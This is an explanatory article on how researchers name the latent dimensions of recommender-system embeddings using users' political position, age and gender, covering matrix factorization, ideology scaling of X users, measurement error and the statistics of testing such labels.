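# Labelling the dimensions of recommender embeddings with known attributes of users

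## What recommender embeddings are and what labelling a dimension means

A recommender system is software that searches a large collection of films, articles, products or accounts for the few that a particular user is likely to want. During training, many of these systems assign each user and each item a list of numbers, which represents a point in an abstract space. Researchers call this arrangement an embedding, or a latent space. Training sets the numbers to the values that best predict what users do. The numbers have no labels, because no engineer specifies that the fourth one, for example, should stand for age or a liking for horror films.

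Labelling means trying to name the dimensions afterwards. A researcher takes a user attribute, which is a fact about users measured outside the recommender, such as Left-Right political position, age or gender, and checks whether users' positions in the space depend on it. If right-wing users tend towards one end of a line through the space and left-wing users towards the other, that is evidence for calling the line "Left-Right". Most of the difficulty is in judging how strong that evidence is and what follows from it.

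### From a table of interactions to a space

The data is a table, R, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The cell r_ui records what user u did with item i, such as the star rating they gave it or the number of times they shared links to a website. Most cells are empty because no user rates or shares more than a small fraction of the items. Making recommendations by learning from this table alone, with no description of the users or items, is called collaborative filtering.

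Matrix factorization is a widely used form of it. The method replaces the big table with two narrow ones, a user matrix P that holds k numbers for each user and an item matrix Q that holds k numbers for each item, chosen so that their product comes close to the original:

R ≈ PQᵀ

The predicted relevance of an item to a user is then the inner product of their two lists, the sum of the products of matching coordinates:

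r̂_ui = p_u · q_i = p_u1·q_i1 + p_u2·q_i2 + … + p_uk·q_ik

The number k is small. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), the standard introduction to the method, describes models with about 20 to 100 such factors. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026), 12 factors gave the best accuracy for a table of nearly 40,000 Twitter users and 426,014 web domains.

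Training consists of finding good values for P and Q. In the version that Koren and his co-authors set out, the software minimises

Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ(‖p_u‖² + ‖q_i‖²)

where the sum runs over the known ratings. The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large coordinates, which keeps the model from memorising the quirks of its data, and λ sets the balance between the two. One common way of solving the problem is to hold the items fixed and compute the best position for every user, then hold the users fixed and compute the best position for every item, and so on in turns until the values settle. With counts of shared links, a researcher can instead treat an empty cell as a zero and fit the whole table.

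A made-up example with three users, three news sites and two dimensions shows how this works. The learned coordinates are in brackets. Each cell shows how often the user shared the site, followed by an arrow and the model's prediction.

| | Site A (2, 0) | Site B (1, 1) | Site C (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 0) | 4 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Ben (0, 2) | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 |
| Chloe (1.2, 0) | 3 → 2.4 | 0 → 1.2 | 0 → 0 |

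Chloe has shared only Site A. With the sites held where they are, (1.2, 0) is the position that brings the predictions closest to her row, if no coordinate may be negative. To rank the sites for her, the recommender computes three inner products:

- Site A: 1.2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2.4
- Site B: 1.2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1.2
- Site C: 1.2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0

Chloe already shares Site A, so the recommender offers her Site B. The model predicts 1.2 for Site B where the table holds a zero, and this error produces the recommendation. Two dimensions are too few to describe a person who shares only Site A, so the model places Chloe near Ana, who shares both sites.

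Suppose Site A is a left-wing paper, Site B a mainstream one and Site C a right-wing one. Then the first coordinate has something to do with left-wing reading, although the model learned it from counts of links and nothing in the table concerned politics.

### Dimensions and directions

A dimension is one coordinate axis of the embedding as the trained model stores it, such as the first number in every user's list. A direction is any line through the space. A user's position along a direction is a weighted sum of all of that user's coordinates. A dimension is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

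The difference matters when an attribute spreads over several coordinates. A fourth user, Dora, shares all three sites heavily and sits at (2, 2). If a survey places Ana on the left, Ben on the right and Dora in the centre, neither dimension alone can separate all three, because Dora has the same first coordinate as Ana and the same second coordinate as Ben. But the direction "first coordinate minus second" gives Ana 2, Dora 0 and Ben −2, the same order as in the survey. Left-Right position can therefore be read from this embedding even though neither stored dimension represents it.

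Studies of real recommenders differ in whether they test single dimensions or search for a direction. Faverjon and colleagues tested the twelve stored dimensions of their model one at a time. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) searched for the best direction through an approximate, 256-dimensional reconstruction of the embedding behind friend recommendations on X, formerly Twitter. Because such a search can adjust 256 weights, it will find a good direction more often than a test of single dimensions will find a good dimension, but it is also more likely to find one by chance.

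Research on other kinds of model gives some reason to expect a concept to correspond to a direction that combines several dimensions, rather than to a single dimension. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) reviews an experiment on image-recognition networks in which Fong and Vedaldi compared single internal units with combinations of them. Encoding one visual concept usually took several units. TCAV, another method in the survey, represents a concept as a direction. For stripes, the researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, finds the plane that separates the two groups inside the network, and uses the direction perpendicular to that plane. These findings may not carry over to recommenders, some of which impose constraints, mainly non-negative coordinates, that can affect whether single dimensions carry meaning. Still, there is no general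 reason why a concept that matters to people should line up with one of the axes produced by training.

### The labelling procedure

Whatever the recommender and whatever the attribute, the work goes through four steps.

1. Train a recommender, or obtain the embedding of one that already exists.
2. Measure an attribute of the users independently of the recommender.
3. Compute how strongly positions in the embedding depend on the attribute.
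4. Test the resulting label on data that played no part in producing it.

The independence in step 2 guards against circularity. If a researcher guessed Chloe's politics from the sites she shares, finding the same politics in a model trained on those shares would show nothing new. Faverjon and colleagues therefore trained their model on shared links and estimated politics from the politicians each user followed. They call political position an "implicit" feature because the model never received it as an input. The separation is not total, since a person's opinions shape both whom they follow and what they share. This shared influence is also why the embedding can reflect political position.

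The dependence in step 3 can run in two directions, which are easy to confuse. Faverjon distinguishes them in the slides *Identification and reduction of political information in algorithmic representation on recommender systems*: users with different attitudes may have different positions, and users at different positions may have different attitudes. Suppose one far-right user in ten scores high on a dimension and everybody else scores zero. A high score then identifies a far-right user almost with certainty, but knowing that someone is far-right is little help in predicting their score. Whether the dimension deserves the label "far right" depends on which direction the researcher cares about.

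Step 4 is possible in part because users and items share one space. If a dimension separates right-wing from left-wing users, it should also separate the websites they favour. Faverjon and colleagues checked this using a 2021 study by Cointet and others, which had sorted French media outlets into political categories based on the hyperlinks between them, not the behaviour of Twitter users. A label that passes such a test is much more credible than one that rests on a single correlation, because errors in the measured attribute are unlikely to recur in the second source.

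### Other ways of explaining a recommender

Zhang and colleagues sort explanations of neural networks by form, and two of their types are relevant here. In a hidden-semantics explanation, the researcher works out what some internal part of a trained model stands for. In an attribution explanation, the researcher assigns credit or blame for an output to the input features. In an audit, as Faverjon and colleagues describe it, investigators assess what the system recommended to whom without examining the inside of the model, so an audit fits neither type.

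In Chloe's case, an auditor would record that the system offered her Site B, and might count how often it offers mainstream sites to people who read left-wing ones. A researcher studying attribution would ask how much her three shares of Site A contributed to the score of 1.2. A researcher studying hidden semantics would ask what the first coordinate means, and labelling a dimension is this type of research.

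The terminology does not follow this distinction neatly. Faverjon and colleagues derive their method from both attribution and hidden-semantics techniques, and they call their main measure an "attribution factor". It measures how far users' average position on a dimension shifts with their politics. This describes the inside of the model, so a large attribution factor does not by itself show that anyone's recommendations change.

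An audit examines the recommendations people receive and needs no access to the model, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind them. If left-wing users receive left-wing articles, the cause may be the ranking, the accounts they follow or the articles available that day. A labelled dimension suggests a possible mechanism and gives an engineer something specific to change.

### From films to people

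The practice of labelling dimensions began with items. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, by about 500,000 customers of more than 17,000 films, and offered a million dollars for a 10 per cent improvement on its own predictions. Koren and colleagues were leading the contest when they published their introduction, which plotted films by their first two coordinates. The first axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones, such as *Armageddon*. They named the axes by looking at the films at the ends, without measuring anything, and relied on the judgement of "someone familiar with the movies shown". They also allowed that some dimensions might be completely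 uninterpretable.

Researchers adopted the idea that an embedding's coordinates form a space of meaningful features faster than they tested it. *Extracting Features from Ratings* (2011) found this idea throughout the literature and proposed assessing the semantic structure systematically.

Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, interpreted item dimensions by prediction instead of by eye. They factorized 20 million ratings from the MovieLens film site, then trained a separate model for each item dimension to predict a film's coordinate from published descriptions of it: genre, director, keywords, and plot devices catalogued by the website TV Tropes. Replacing the learned coordinates with the predicted ones produced a "shadow model", which makes roughly the same recommendations as the original from inputs people can read. They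 could then vary one input, such as the genre, and see how much a predicted rating changed.

To test whether such explanations recover real tastes, they simulated users whose preferences they had set, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the explanations matched those preferences. With three types of user and a three-dimensional model, the score was 0.75, compared with 0.51 when they matched the explanations against partly scrambled preferences. With ten types and fifteen dimensions, the scores were 0.22 and 0.19. When they built the factorization by hand so that it held the preferences exactly, the method recovered them perfectly. So at least some of the poor labels may have arisen because the trained recommender had not learned the preferences, rather than because the labelling went wrong.

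Later work on items built readable descriptions into the model. For example, *Harnessing Latent Space Semantics for Enhanced Interpretability of Recommender Systems* (Donkers, 2024) tied the latent dimensions to tags and to the text of users' reviews.

A label that describes users makes a different kind of claim from one that describes films. In a factorization of film ratings, a user's coordinate on a dimension measures how much that user likes films that score high on it. If the films at one end are aimed at men, a user at that end likes films aimed at men, but may well be a woman. Knowing the films is therefore not enough to show that the dimension is related to users' gender, which requires comparing users' coordinates with their known genders.

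Attributes of users are also harder to obtain than those of items. A film's genre is listed in a catalogue, but a user's politics has to come from a survey or from an estimate that has its own errors. Users' attributes are often correlated, so a dimension that seems to follow politics may really follow age. The stakes are also much higher than in labelling films, which requires no consent from the thing labelled. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that rules in the European Union, Switzerland, Brazil and South Korea forbid processing political opinions without explicit consent.

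### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that a recommender "has learned users' politics" can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as if it proved the others.

The weakest claim is that the embedding encodes the attribute, meaning that someone with access to the embedding could infer the attribute from it at least roughly, perhaps by combining many coordinates. A correlation between the attribute and some direction is enough to support this claim, provided that the correlation holds for users whose data was not used to find the direction.

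A stronger claim is that one particular dimension stands for the attribute. This requires the attribute to show up mainly on that dimension, and the dimension to follow that attribute more closely than it follows others. Dora's case shows how an attribute can be encoded even though this claim is false. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti set out to show that a Left-Right direction exists, that it affects recommendations, and that it is separate from the directions for other attributes, such as age and gender. If it is separate, the label is not just picking up one of those other attributes. That does not tie the label to any stored dimension, and they do not claim that it does.

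The claim with practical consequences is that the recommender uses the attribute, meaning that the encoded information changes what people are offered. This doesn't follow from the attribute being encoded, even though every coordinate enters the inner product. If the three news sites all have a third coordinate of 1, a user's own third coordinate adds the same amount to all three scores and doesn't change their order. Such a dimension could easily arise from differences in how active users are. If older users share more links, anyone with access to the embedding could estimate age from this dimension, even though it has no effect on the ranking.

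A correlation is therefore not enough to show that a recommender uses a labelled dimension. Researchers have to examine how items vary along the dimension or, better, change users' positions along it and recompute the recommendations. Even then, the result shows the effect of the positions, which other traits may have helped produce. Faverjon and colleagues ran the second kind of test, but accept that they cannot establish from their observational data whether Left-Right opinions cause users' positions.

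## How the users' attributes are measured

Researchers learn users' politics, age or gender either by asking the users or by inferring these attributes from their public behaviour. The studies of Twitter and X mostly use inference. Any error in an inferred attribute affects every correlation computed from it, and can make the correlation too low or too high.

### Placing people by the politicians they follow

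Ideology scaling estimates political positions from choices, such as votes in a parliament. In 2015 the political scientist Pablo Barberá adapted it to Twitter, assuming that people tend to follow politicians whose views are close to their own. Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the political landscape from data traces*, applied his method to France. In February 2023 they collected the followers of all 886 members of parliament (MPs) who had an account on X, and kept those who followed at least three MPs. That left 883 MPs and 978,206 followers, with 9.6 million follow links between them.

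The model gives user i a position φᵢ and MP j a position φⱼ in a space of several dimensions. The probability that the user follows the MP is

P(i follows j) = logistic(αᵢ + βⱼ − γ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖²)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. αᵢ is how readily the user follows MPs in general, βⱼ is how popular the MP is, and γ is how much the distance between them matters. Without βⱼ, a party leader whom everyone follows would seem politically close to everyone.

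Suppose αᵢ + βⱼ is −1 and γ is 1. If the user and the MP have the same position, the probability that the user follows the MP is 27 per cent. The probability falls to 12 per cent at a distance of 1 and to less than 1 per cent at a distance of 2.

The researchers see only who follows whom, and look for the positions that best explain those links. Barberá estimated the positions with a slow simulation method. Vendeville and colleagues used correspondence analysis, a faster approximation. It places MPs close together if they share followers, and users close together if they follow similar sets of MPs.

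They chose follows over reposts because reposts depend on the news. Their data on shared links covers a period that included Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a bitter dispute over French pensions, and either could have changed who reposted whom. Follows are steadier, but a follow is not always an endorsement. A journalist may follow MPs from every party, and some people follow politicians they strongly dislike. The model has no term for these motives, so it will misplace some of these users.

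### Turning positions into a Left-Right scale

The estimated positions have no fixed orientation. The formula contains only the distances between users and MPs, and shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole map doesn't change those distances, so we can't determine from the follow links which direction is politically left. The first axis the software outputs often resembles the country's main political divide, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

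To fix the orientation, researchers use political parties as landmarks. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to place Europe's parties on numerical scales. According to *Your most telling friends* (2021), an earlier study of French MPs on Twitter, 421 of them took part in the 2019 wave. On the Left-Right scale, 0 is the leftmost position a party can have, 5 is the centre and 10 is the rightmost. The calibration then has three steps:

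1. Average the estimated positions of each party's MPs to get a position for the party.
2. Find the weights w and the constant b for which b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … comes closest to the experts' scores for the parties.
3. Apply the same formula to every user.

Repeating this with the experts' scores for anti-elite rhetoric gives an anti-elite scale. The second scale is necessary for France because La France Insoumise, on the left, and the Rassemblement National, on the right, both campaign against elites. A Left-Right scale alone places them far apart and doesn't show this similarity.

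The only landmarks for the scales are the nine parties in the French data that the 2019 survey covers, and one of them, Debout la France, has a single MP there. Vendeville and colleagues used eight dimensions of the follower space, so each scale has eight weights and a constant, which is enough to reproduce any nine party scores exactly. A penalty on large weights prevents a perfect fit, and the parties are 0.63 points from their expert scores on average, over all the scales. With so many weights for so few parties, that closeness is weak evidence that the scales are right for individuals.

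Individuals can also fall outside the range of the parties, and about 3 per cent of users have Left-Right positions below 0 or above 10. In *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks*, Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues (2024) used the same two-stage method on 230,254 French users and found that their positions spread more widely than those of MPs. They concluded that the public holds more extreme attitudes than its politicians. Part of the spread may be noise, because in the 2023 data an MP's position is estimated from nearly 11,000 followers on average, and a user's from about ten follows.

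### Checks against what users write about themselves

Some people state their politics in their profile biography. The scaling doesn't use this text, so it offers an independent check. Vendeville and colleagues had human annotators label biographies, separately had a language model label many more, and tested whether the scales separated opposite groups. They measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group falls on the expected side of a randomly chosen member of the other, which would be 0.5 by chance.

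| Scale (2019 survey) | Groups compared | AUC, human labels | AUC, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-Right | left / right | 0.992 | 0.931 |
| European Union | eurosceptic / pro-European | 0.967 | 0.917 |
| Anti-elite | elite / populist | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Environment | economic focus / pro-environment | – | 0.639 |

The Left-Right result is excellent, but the test was easy. The annotators counted only explicit statements in users' biographies, such as "Teacher, always on the left". They found 3,568 such users, fewer than four in every thousand. These people probably hold firmer views than most, so the test shows that the scale separates committed left-wingers from committed right-wingers. It gives little evidence of whether a user at 5.5 is to the right of a user at 4.5.

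The check on the anti-elite scale is weaker for a different reason. Few people describe themselves as pro-elite, so the annotators used occupation instead, and labelled as "elite" those whose biographies mentioned high-paying jobs or work in fields such as finance, technology or diplomacy. The check therefore compares people with certain jobs to people with certain opinions. The human annotators also left out holders of political office, whereas the instructions to the language model included them. The humans, who read only a selection of biographies, labelled 416 people as elite, and the language model labelled 51,070. Occupation would also be hard to use as an attribute in its own right, because many biographies mention no job and the categories are a matter of judgement.

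### Comparison with a representative survey

*Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure* (Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti, 2026) compares the positions of X users with the answers of 1,417 French respondents to the 2023 European Social Survey, whose sample represents the national population. The comparison shows whether the population on X resembles the French population, but not whether any individual's position is correct, because the survey respondents and the X users were different people.

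The two distributions were similar for some attributes. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (everyone at opposite ends), the gap between them was below 0.15 for Left-Right, although X users leaned further right, and below 0.1 for anti-elitism and European integration. For social liberalism it was above 0.4. Some of this gap may come from the wording, because the survey asked only whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, which most respondents accepted, while the experts' scale covers liberal policies more broadly.

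The bigger difference is that opinions on different topics correlate more strongly on X than in the survey. Across eight political topics, the average strength of the statistically significant correlations was 0.56 on X and 0.18 in the survey. Anti-elitism and opposition to the European Union correlated at 0.97 on X, while no pair of topics in the survey exceeded 0.41.

Political opinion may be more tightly structured online, as the paper concludes, but the measurements would produce a difference of this kind even if it were not. Every position on X comes from the same few follower dimensions, mapped onto scales using about ten parties as reference points. If the parties that oppose the European Union also attack elites, users will appear to combine the two views, whether or not they do. Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge in the dataset paper that the structure of French party opinion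 constrains the positions. The environment scale also suggests this, because it correlates almost perfectly with the main Left-Right divide on X but is poor at separating users whose biographies mention the environment from those whose biographies mention the economy. The survey has the opposite weakness, because answers to single questions contain a lot of random error, which lowers correlations.

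The anti-elite scale and the European Union scale have a correlation of 0.97, so they are practically the same measurement. A dimension that correlates strongly with one will correlate strongly with both, so the labels do not show which scale it should be named after.

### Who is missing

Ideology scaling can place only people who follow politicians. The three-MP rule exists because following only one MP gives almost no information about a person's ideology, and because people who know more about politics fit the model better. The rule also removes everybody with little interest in politics, whose politics may matter least to their recommendations.

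In the X study, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took their political labels from an earlier dataset of 494,065 users, described in *Attitudinally-positioned European sample dataset* (Ramaciotti Morales, Royo-Letelier and colleagues, 2024). The dataset covered 8,249 of the 26,509 accounts in the study, or 31.1 per cent. Those accounts had much the same spread of positions as the full dataset, which is reassuring about the labelled accounts but doesn't show where the unlabelled ones stand. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore also examined the accounts, words and hashtags typical of users at each end of their Left-Right direction, including users without a political label.

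Users' activity and popularity also skew the results. Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti found that the most active X users were more polarised than average and less like the general public, while the most popular users were closer to the general public. A label that works for one group may work less well for another.

### Age, gender and interests

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated age and gender with M3, a model that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019). M3 uses a profile's picture, names and biography to estimate the probability that the user is female and the probability that they belong to each of four age groups: up to 18, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 or over. It produced estimates for 24,425 accounts, about three times as many as had political labels.

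The researchers checked M3 by comparing its output with what the study's volunteers had reported about themselves. M3 scored an F1 of 0.84 for gender and an average of 0.82 for the age groups. F1 combines the share of M3's "female" labels that are correct with the share of women it labels correctly, and a perfect score is 1. The volunteers were mostly left-leaning men over 35 who had agreed to install a browser plug-in, so M3's accuracy may differ on other accounts.

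These labels are also coarse. The gender scale runs from "almost certainly male" to "almost certainly female", so it measures M3's confidence as well as the user's gender. A woman with a cartoon as her profile picture may score in the middle. The top age group includes both 41-year-olds and 80-year-olds. This matters for a political topic, because a model could separate middle-aged from retired users very well without scoring any better.

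Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured users' interests from their posts. They collected up to 200 recent posts from each of 25,080 users, translated those that were not in English, and used software to sort all the posts into 19 topics. A user's interest in news is the share of their posts that the software classed as news. This measures what people post about, so someone who reads the news all day but posts only about football will score low.

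### What measurement error does

Suppose the inferred attribute a is the true attribute t plus a random error e that has nothing to do with the embedding. The error doesn't change how a user's position x varies together with the attribute, but it widens the spread of the attribute, and a correlation divides by that spread. Reliability is the share of the variation in a that comes from t. The result is

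observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If an attribute is measured with a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of 0.8, which is 0.89. An observed correlation of 0.50 therefore corresponds to a true one of about 0.56, and a perfect match between the embedding and the attribute would give an observed correlation of 0.89.

Differences in label accuracy complicate comparisons between attributes. In the X study, the best direction for Left-Right had a correlation of 0.887 and the best direction for gender only 0.384. Some of this gap may be due to less accurate gender labels, rather than to the recommender having learned more about politics than about gender. If half the users were women and M3 made equally many mistakes about each sex, an F1 of 0.84 would mean that it labelled 84 per cent of users correctly. Its labels would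 then correlate with true gender at 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Dividing 0.384 by 0.68 to correct roughly for these errors gives 0.56, still well short of 0.887. M3 would have to be wrong about 28 per cent of users for its errors to account for the whole gap.

Noise also makes it harder to rule out other explanations. A researcher can adjust for age to show that a "Left-Right" direction is not about age, but adjusting for a noisy age label removes only part of age's influence. In the X study, inferred Left-Right position had a correlation of 0.128 with inferred age, though the true correlation is probably somewhat higher.

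The reliability of the Left-Right scale is hard to determine. Vendeville and colleagues recomputed their positions without accounts that had fewer than 25 followers, and the new positions correlated with the old at 0.909 or more on every scale. Positions based on the 2019 and 2023 expert surveys correlated at 0.869 or more on the four scales common to both surveys. These figures show that the method is stable, but they don't measure reliability, because both versions use largely the same follow links, and a user who follows a misleading set of MPs will be misplaced in both. A better test would be to split each user's followed MPs into two halves and estimate the user's position separately from each, at least for users who follow enough MPs.

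Errors can also inflate a correlation if the label and the embedding share them. For example, the journalist who votes left may follow right-wing MPs for work. Ideology scaling then places her on the right, and a recommender that learns from follows may do the same, so the label and the embedding agree on the wrong position. If true positions have a variance of 1, and the label and the embedding each add independent errors with a variance of 0.25, the two correlate at 0.80. If the errors are identical, they correlate perfectly, although neither is more accurate.

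If the label's errors were purely random, the 0.887 correlation for Left-Right would require the label to have a reliability of at least 0.79, which it may well have. But the X embedding was itself reconstructed partly from follow links, so some of the agreement may come from shared errors. Some may also come from searching 256 dimensions for the best direction.

A label based on follows is not fully independent of the recommender it is supposed to describe, because the recommender can influence whom users follow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a report that X's "Who to follow" suggestions produce more than an eighth of all follow links. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) describes an experiment in which X's algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. Nature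 Asia (2026) adds that people who started with the algorithmic feed and switched to the chronological one barely changed whom they followed. The accounts belonged to activists, not MPs, so the effect on the Left-Right scale may be small.

Asking people directly avoids most of this overlap. Researchers who studied Facebook Likes had questionnaire scores for their users, and the errors in a questionnaire have little to do with which pages someone liked. But Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti suspect that survey respondents choose the middle of a scale too often. Self-reports are also scarce. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked their 682 volunteers to state their politics, age and gender, but had no such answers for the thousands of accounts that X recommended, so they used the volunteers' answers only to check the inferred attributes.

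## How dependence between a dimension and an attribute is measured

Researchers can use several measures of how closely users' positions in the embedding are related to their measured attributes, and these can give conflicting results on the same data. If a researcher searches many dimensions for the best match to an attribute, that match will look related to the attribute even if none of the dimensions is.

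### One dimension and one attribute

The most familiar measure is Pearson's correlation. For a dimension L and an attribute Φ it is

r = cov(L, Φ) / (σ_L · σ_Φ)

The covariance, cov, is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, and σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The result lies between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of one variable's variation explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

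Suppose five users are at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the Left-Right scale, and their coordinates on a dimension are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The coordinate rises at every step but by unequal amounts, so Pearson's correlation is 0.93. Spearman's correlation, which replaces every value with its rank before doing the same calculation, is 1. Spearman's is safer when a few users have very large coordinates, because those users can dominate Pearson's.

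Both correlations can miss a relationship that reverses direction. For example, users on the far left and far right might both score high on a dimension that follows hostility to elites, while everyone else scores low. If the two sides mirror each other, both correlations with Left-Right position are zero, even though the dimension depends on that position.

Mutual information does detect such a pattern:

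I(L; Φ) = Σ p(l, φ) · log₂ [ p(l, φ) / (p(l) · p(φ)) ]

Mutual information compares how often each combination of position and attribute occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. It is measured in bits and is zero only if they are independent. If half the users are left-wing and half right-wing, identifying a user's side takes one bit, and a dimension that puts 80 per cent of each group on the correct side gives 0.28 bits. Mutual information doesn't show whether high values on the dimension correspond to left or right. With continuous coordinates, it also depends on how the researcher groups or smooths the values.

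### The attribution factor

Faverjon and colleagues wanted a measure that shows which part of the political scale a dimension responds to. Their local attribution factor for dimension L_j at attribute value φ is

S_j(φ) = ( E[L_j | Φ = φ] − E[L_j] ) / σ_j

E[L_j | Φ = φ] is the average position of users whose attribute equals φ, and E[L_j] is the average position of all users. If users at 9 on the Left-Right scale have a local factor of 1.6, their average position is 1.6 standard deviations above the average for all users.

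The global attribution factor averages the size of these shifts over the whole range of the attribute, ignoring their signs:

S_j,Φ = 1 / (φ_max − φ_min) · ∫ |S_j(φ)| dφ

In practice the researcher has to estimate the averages from groups of users. In this made-up example, five equal bins cover the Left-Right scale:

| Midpoint of bin | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
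| Local factor | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | +1.6 |

The global factor is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 1.6) / 5 = 0.44. Weighting each bin by its share of users gives 0.32. Pearson's correlation, with each user placed at the midpoint of their bin, is 0.39. The correlation ratio, which is the square root of the share of variation in the coordinate that lies between the bins, is 0.54.

The global factor gives every stretch of the scale equal weight, however few people occupy it, so the far-right tenth of users accounts for 0.32 of the 0.44. In the weighted average, they account for half of the total. Pearson's correlation is lower than the correlation ratio because positions barely change from left to centre-right and then jump, which a straight line fits badly. The correlation ratio allows any pattern across the bins, and it squares the deviations, which gives the jump more influence.

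The differences grow when the extreme group is small. Suppose the far-right bin holds only 1 per cent of users, and their average position is still 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The other bins hold 33, 33, 22 and 11 per cent, and all have the same average position, just below the mean.

| Measure | Far right is 10% of users | Far right is 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Global attribution factor | 0.44 | 0.33 |
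| Average weighted by users | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Correlation ratio | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The global factor falls by only a quarter, while Pearson's correlation falls almost to zero. Neither measure is wrong, and the choice depends on the question. A regulator worried about how a platform treats a small extremist group may prefer the global factor, whereas someone asking how well the dimension describes users in general should weight by users.

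Sparse groups also make the global factor less reliable. The average position of 40 randomly chosen users will typically differ from the general mean by about 0.13 standard deviations, and because the formula ignores signs, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. A dimension unrelated to politics will therefore have a global factor above zero. The range runs from the attribute's lowest value to its highest, so a few users far outside the usual 0 to 10 could also account for a substantial part of the global factor.

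The factor also has no fixed maximum. If a dimension took one value for 1 per cent of users and another for everybody else, its factor for membership of that small group, averaged over the two categories, would be about 5. A factor of 0.5 for politics therefore does not necessarily indicate as strong a relationship as a factor of 0.5 for gender. Faverjon and colleagues compared their results with mutual information, both correlations and two other standard tests, and found them largely consistent, so their main findings are less likely to depend on the choice of measure.

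### From dimensions to directions

If an attribute is spread over several dimensions, the researcher needs to find the direction along which users' positions correlate most strongly with it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find this direction. CCA can relate two sets of variables, but with a single attribute it reduces to ordinary linear regression.

Write p_u for the coordinates of user u and a_u for the attribute. Regression finds the constant b and the weights w that minimise

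Σ (a_u − b − w · p_u)²

The leftover errors of this regression have no correlation with any coordinate, because otherwise the regression could have used that coordinate to reduce them. For any direction v, it follows that

corr(v · p, a) = corr(v · p, w · p) × corr(w · p, a)

The first factor on the right can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 when v points the same way as w. The regression weights therefore give the direction with the highest correlation. The square of that correlation is R², the share of variation in the attribute that the embedding accounts for.

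In the example with Ana at (2, 0), Dora at (2, 2) and Ben at (0, 2), each dimension alone has an absolute correlation of 0.87 with Left-Right position, while the direction "first coordinate minus second" has a correlation of 1.

The weights don't show which dimensions represent the attribute. Suppose the first dimension reflects both politics and general activity, and the second reflects only activity. The best direction for politics subtracts the second from the first to remove the activity. The second dimension then has as large a weight as the first, even though it has nothing to do with politics.

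Researchers can compare the directions for two attributes, such as politics and age, by computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. They can also correlate users' positions along the two directions. The results may differ because, if very active users score high on every dimension, positions along two perpendicular directions will correlate. A small cosine alone therefore does not show that the embedding orders users differently by politics and by age.

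### How large a correlation chance produces

The perfect correlation for Ana, Dora and Ben is uninformative. With only three users, two adjustable weights and a constant, we could find a direction that reproduced their political positions exactly, whatever positions the survey had given them. Larger studies have a milder form of the same problem.

If the attribute has no relation to the embedding, the expected R² is

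E[R²] = k / (n − 1)

where k is the number of dimensions and n the number of labelled users. Each dimension accounts, by luck, for an average of 1/(n − 1) of the variation. The X study had 256 dimensions and 8,249 users with political labels, which gives 256 / 8,248 = 0.031, or a correlation of about 0.18. With only 300 labelled users, meaningless labels would typically produce a correlation of about 0.93.

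Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a permutation test to measure how strong a correlation can arise by chance. They shuffled the attribute among the users, searched for the best direction again, recorded its correlation, and repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a higher correlation than the real attribute does. For Left-Right position, a correlation had to reach 0.194 to be significant at the 1 per cent level. The theoretical distribution of R² for normally distributed data gives the same threshold to three decimal places.

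Against this background, the actual correlation of 0.887 is not a product of the search. The usual correction for the number of dimensions is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

The correction reduces R² from 0.787 to 0.780 and the correlation from 0.887 to about 0.883. It does not address errors shared by the label and the embedding, which are a more serious concern.

Both the formula and the permutation test assume that users are independent. But members of a community on a social network follow the same accounts, so they have similar positions in the embedding, and they often have similar politics too. Shuffling individual labels removes the similarity of labels within communities, which makes the chance level too low. In the extreme case where 8,249 users formed 500 equal groups whose members had identical positions and politics, there would be only 500 independent observations,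 and 256 dimensions together would produce a correlation of about 0.72 by chance. Real communities are much less uniform, but a low p-value may still show only that the attribute varies by community, as users' home towns or favourite football clubs might. Shuffling labels between whole communities would be a stricter test.

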